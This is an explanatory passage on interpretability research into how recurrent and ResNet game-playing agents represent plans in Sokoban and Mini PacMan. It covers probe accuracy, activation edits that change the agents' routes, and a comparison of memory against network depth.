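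| DRC(1,9) | Bush and colleagues | 9 | 100 million | Reading and editing |
| DRC(9,1) | Bush and colleagues | 9 | 100 million | Reading and editing |
| ResNet, 9 blocks | Taufeeque and colleagues | 9 | 2 billion | Reading only |
| ResNet, 24 blocks | Bush and colleagues | 24 | 250 million | Reading and editing |

### Recurrent networks of other shapes

DRC(1,1) has one recurrent layer and runs it once per move. The box-direction probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained on it reached an F1 of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3) on hard ones. The probe predicted the next few pushes well but was worse at distant ones. As with DRC(3,3), the decoded plan improves during thinking steps, and the agent paces at the start of levels. Forced thinking removed about 60% of its early cycles, compared with about 75% for DRC(3,3).

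DRC(1,1)'s short-range plans may partly reflect a lack of time, because it needs nine game steps to do as many layer passes as DRC(3,3) does before its first move. Extra thinking steps help DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions, but the group found no such trend for DRC(1,1), which suggests that time is not the only problem. DRC(1,1) may also lack room for long plans, since it has only 32 hidden channels, while the later analysis of DRC(3,3) found 59 path channels.

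Bush and colleagues trained two networks that help separate the effect of more layers from the effect of more layer passes, because both do nine passes before each move. DRC(1,9) runs a single layer nine times, and DRC(9,1) runs nine different layers once each. DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%, so having more layers seems to help even when the number of passes is the same. With five thinking steps, DRC(9,1) solved an additional 5.3% of medium levels, while DRC(1,9) solved only an additional 0.8%. If the group used 1,000 levels, as it did for its main agent, the 0.8% gain is eight levels and could be chance.

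In DRC(1,9), single-square probes easily beat the raw-board baseline for both boxes and the agent, and the decoded plan became more accurate over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps. In DRC(9,1), the probes could read box arrows reliably only in layers 6 to 8, and agent arrows only in layers 8 and 9. This network also took more moves to arrive at a plan than DRC(1,9) or DRC(3,3) in the illustrated levels, which would make sense if only a few of its nine layers extend the routes.

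The group repeated its shortcut edits on both networks. In DRC(1,9), the agent edits were very successful. The box edits were less successful but still did much better than random vectors. In DRC(9,1), the group had to multiply the probe's vectors by four, and box edits worked much better on layer 6 than on layer 8, although the probe read the box arrows somewhat more accurately on layer 8.

Bush and colleagues suggest that DRC(9,1) represents its box plans in several layers but changes them only in layer 6, and that the last layers compute the agent's own moves. The agent edits fit this account, because they were more successful in later layers. Timing may also matter, because an edit on layer 6 can influence three more layers before the next move, while an edit on layer 8 can influence only one.

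### Networks without memory

Taufeeque and colleagues could also read future pushes from the nine-block ResNet, which has a high success rate even though it carries nothing from one move to the next. Their box-direction probe reached an F1 of 84.5% on medium levels and predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, compared with at least 90% for DRC(3,3).

The 84.5% score is hard to compare with the DRC scores because this probe reads 1,024 numbers per square, from all the blocks together, instead of 192. Probes that read one layer at a time reached at most 63.9%. The group suggests that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The group again gives no raw-board baseline, which matters more for a probe this large.

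The ResNet has to compute its plan from scratch at every move, improving it from layer to layer. Unlike a DRC's plan, the ResNet's doesn't improve over the opening moves of an episode, and thinking steps can't help because the same board always produces the same output. A plan can still last for many moves, since the board changes little between them and the network is likely to compute much the same plan each time.

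The paper's introduction mentions a "causal plan representation" in this ResNet, but the appendix reports no edits, so the network has passed only the prediction half of the group's test for a causally represented plan.

Bush and colleagues both probed and edited their 24-block ResNet. Single-square probes got better at predicting box moves until about the tenth block, and the agent's moves until about the sixteenth, then got worse. The group infers that the network computes the boxes' routes before the agent's. The probes may get worse because the last blocks need to produce only the next move and the value, but nobody has tested this.

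The group also published maps of the first ten blocks on four levels. The network had a successful plan by the tenth block on two of the levels. On one of those two, the first block's map shows two boxes going to the same target, and later maps show one of them going elsewhere. DRC(3,3) made the same kind of correction from tick to tick.

Edits to this ResNet, again with vectors four times as long, were very successful at the first block in both kinds of shortcut level, even though the probes were more accurate at later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the first block forms an initial plan, which is easy to change before the later blocks refine it. Another possible explanation is that each block adds its input to its output, so part of a vector added after the first block reaches all the later ones. An edit there can therefore work well regardless of which block first forms the plan.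 In their conference slides, Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary.

### Can memory replace depth?

The ResNets use many layers to do in one move the computation that a recurrent network can spread over several moves. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off directly in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained agents in a different implementation of Sokoban, from the Jumanji software suite, on 10×10 boards with four boxes. Each agent had between one and 16 layers and ran them once per move, without the extra ticks of DRC(3,3).

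The shallower networks had more or wider parallel blocks in each layer, to keep computation per move roughly equal across designs. The group trained every design both with memory carried from move to move and with memory wiped at each move. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, with at least three random seeds per design. The table shows the average share of 1,000 unfiltered Boxoban test levels that the agents solved at the largest of three computing budgets. For each depth, the group used the design with the best training result.

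| Layers | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 4.6% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 78.5% |
| 8 | 95.7% | 92.0% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 93.0% |

Networks with memory did almost as well with two layers as with four, and at either depth they beat every network without memory. The shallow networks without memory scored very low partly because information can't travel far in them, not only because they plan poorly. Each layer's filters move information by one square, so a network with one layer and no memory can hardly relate a box to a distant target. Eight layers are enough to carry information across the playable area, and going from eight to 16 gained only one point. Memory helps a shallow network partly by giving information several moves to spread.

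Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that the decline at eight and 16 layers with memory may reflect training difficulties, because learning through many layers and many time steps at once is hard. Wiping the memory also leaves the second set of networks with parts designed for a memory they can't use. The group therefore repeated the comparison with a simpler block, where the recurrent version differed only by one extra connection from the previous move. Adding layers again stopped helping at a shallower depth in the recurrent networks.

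#### Reading plans at different depths

Anokhin and colleagues tested whether plans also develop over several moves by applying the agent-direction probe from the earlier work to four recurrent networks, with one, two, four and eight layers. They trained 3×3 probes on 3,000 episodes for each network. They didn't probe box directions or the memoryless networks, and they made no edits.

They compared the probes' recall, which is the share of true arrows each probe found. A probe can gain recall by guessing more arrows, so they set a confidence threshold for each network at which about 93% of the predicted arrows were correct over the first 20 steps. This fixes only the average over those steps, so the share of false arrows at the first move could still differ between networks.

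The four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, and the two-layer network caught up over the next few moves. The one-layer network narrowed its gap to the eight-layer network but didn't close it. If only the total number of layer passes mattered, the two-layer network would need two moves to reach the plan that the four-layer network has after one. The results roughly fit this, but the group didn't compare the networks at equal numbers of passes.

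The comparison also leaves out the levels where slow planning would do the most harm. The group measured recall only on the 906 test levels that all four networks solved, which excludes any level that a shallow network failed because of a hasty first push. It also chose the best of three seeds at each depth, so the curves show how four particular networks behaved. Probing the 16-layer memoryless network would be useful. If memory replaces depth, that network should form in one move the kind of plan that the two-layer network builds over several moves.

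### Mini PacMan needs different labels

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a maze game on a 13×13 grid. The agent collects food from every open square while ghosts chase it. If it takes one of four power pills, the ghosts flee for 20 turns and the agent can eat them. When all the food is gone, the same maze refills with food and new ghosts appear. The game ends when a ghost catches the agent or the agent spends more than 500 steps on one level.

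The group first probed the Mini PacMan network for the agent-direction label from Sokoban and found little sign of it, possibly because the label suits Sokoban's rules better. A Sokoban episode ends when the puzzle is solved, so the label's "never again" value separates the squares on the agent's route from the rest. In Mini PacMan, the agent has to cover the whole maze, often more than once, so it will revisit most squares, and the direction of the next visit may depend on ghosts that haven't appeared yet.

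After some experimentation, the group limited the label to the next 16 steps. Single-square probes could then predict fairly well whether the agent would visit a square, but they were much worse than 3×3 probes at predicting the direction. The group suggests that the network may represent directions spread over neighboring squares, or it may represent only which squares the agent will visit. In the second case, a 3×3 probe could predict many directions from the shape of the path. In Sokoban, by contrast, a single square's activations were enough to predict the direction.

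The decoded squares usually form connected paths, often leading to a pill or, after the agent has taken one, to a ghost it can eat. The network often changes large parts of these paths and seems to consider several paths at once. In their slides, Bush and colleagues describe this as forward-facing planning with a dynamic horizon, meaning the plan extends to the current destination.

A fixed 16-step window fits such a plan badly. If the agent is heading for a pill six steps away, the label also includes ten later steps that the network may not have planned. If the pill is 25 steps away, the label leaves out the last nine. Bush and colleagues think this mismatch may explain the fairly low probe scores.

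A label that ends when the agent next eats a pill or a ghost might fit better. Even that label would sometimes be wrong, because it records the route the agent eventually takes, and a ghost can force the agent to abandon the route it had planned. The group made no edits in Mini PacMan, so it hasn't shown that the agent follows the decoded paths.

### A grid and a good guess

All these networks keep a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so researchers know where to apply the probes. Bush and colleagues point out that many other agents, such as those that control simulated robot bodies with fully connected networks, have no such grid. They suggest using probes that read a whole layer in these agents.

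In Bush's DRC(3,3), a probe that predicted all 64 squares from a layer's full cell state would need 655,360 weights instead of 160, so it could much more easily compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. If the network didn't represent its plan linearly, researchers would need nonlinear probes, which would make this problem worse. A nonlinear probe also has no single vector for each class that researchers could add to the activations, so they would need another way to edit the plan.

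Researchers also have to guess what the plan is about. For Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, Bush and colleagues propose labeling the bricks that the agent will remove over its next ten hits. If the network instead represents where the ball will land, or plans only three hits ahead, the probe would find little. A failed probe rules out only one guess about the plan, as the first attempt on Mini PacMan showed.
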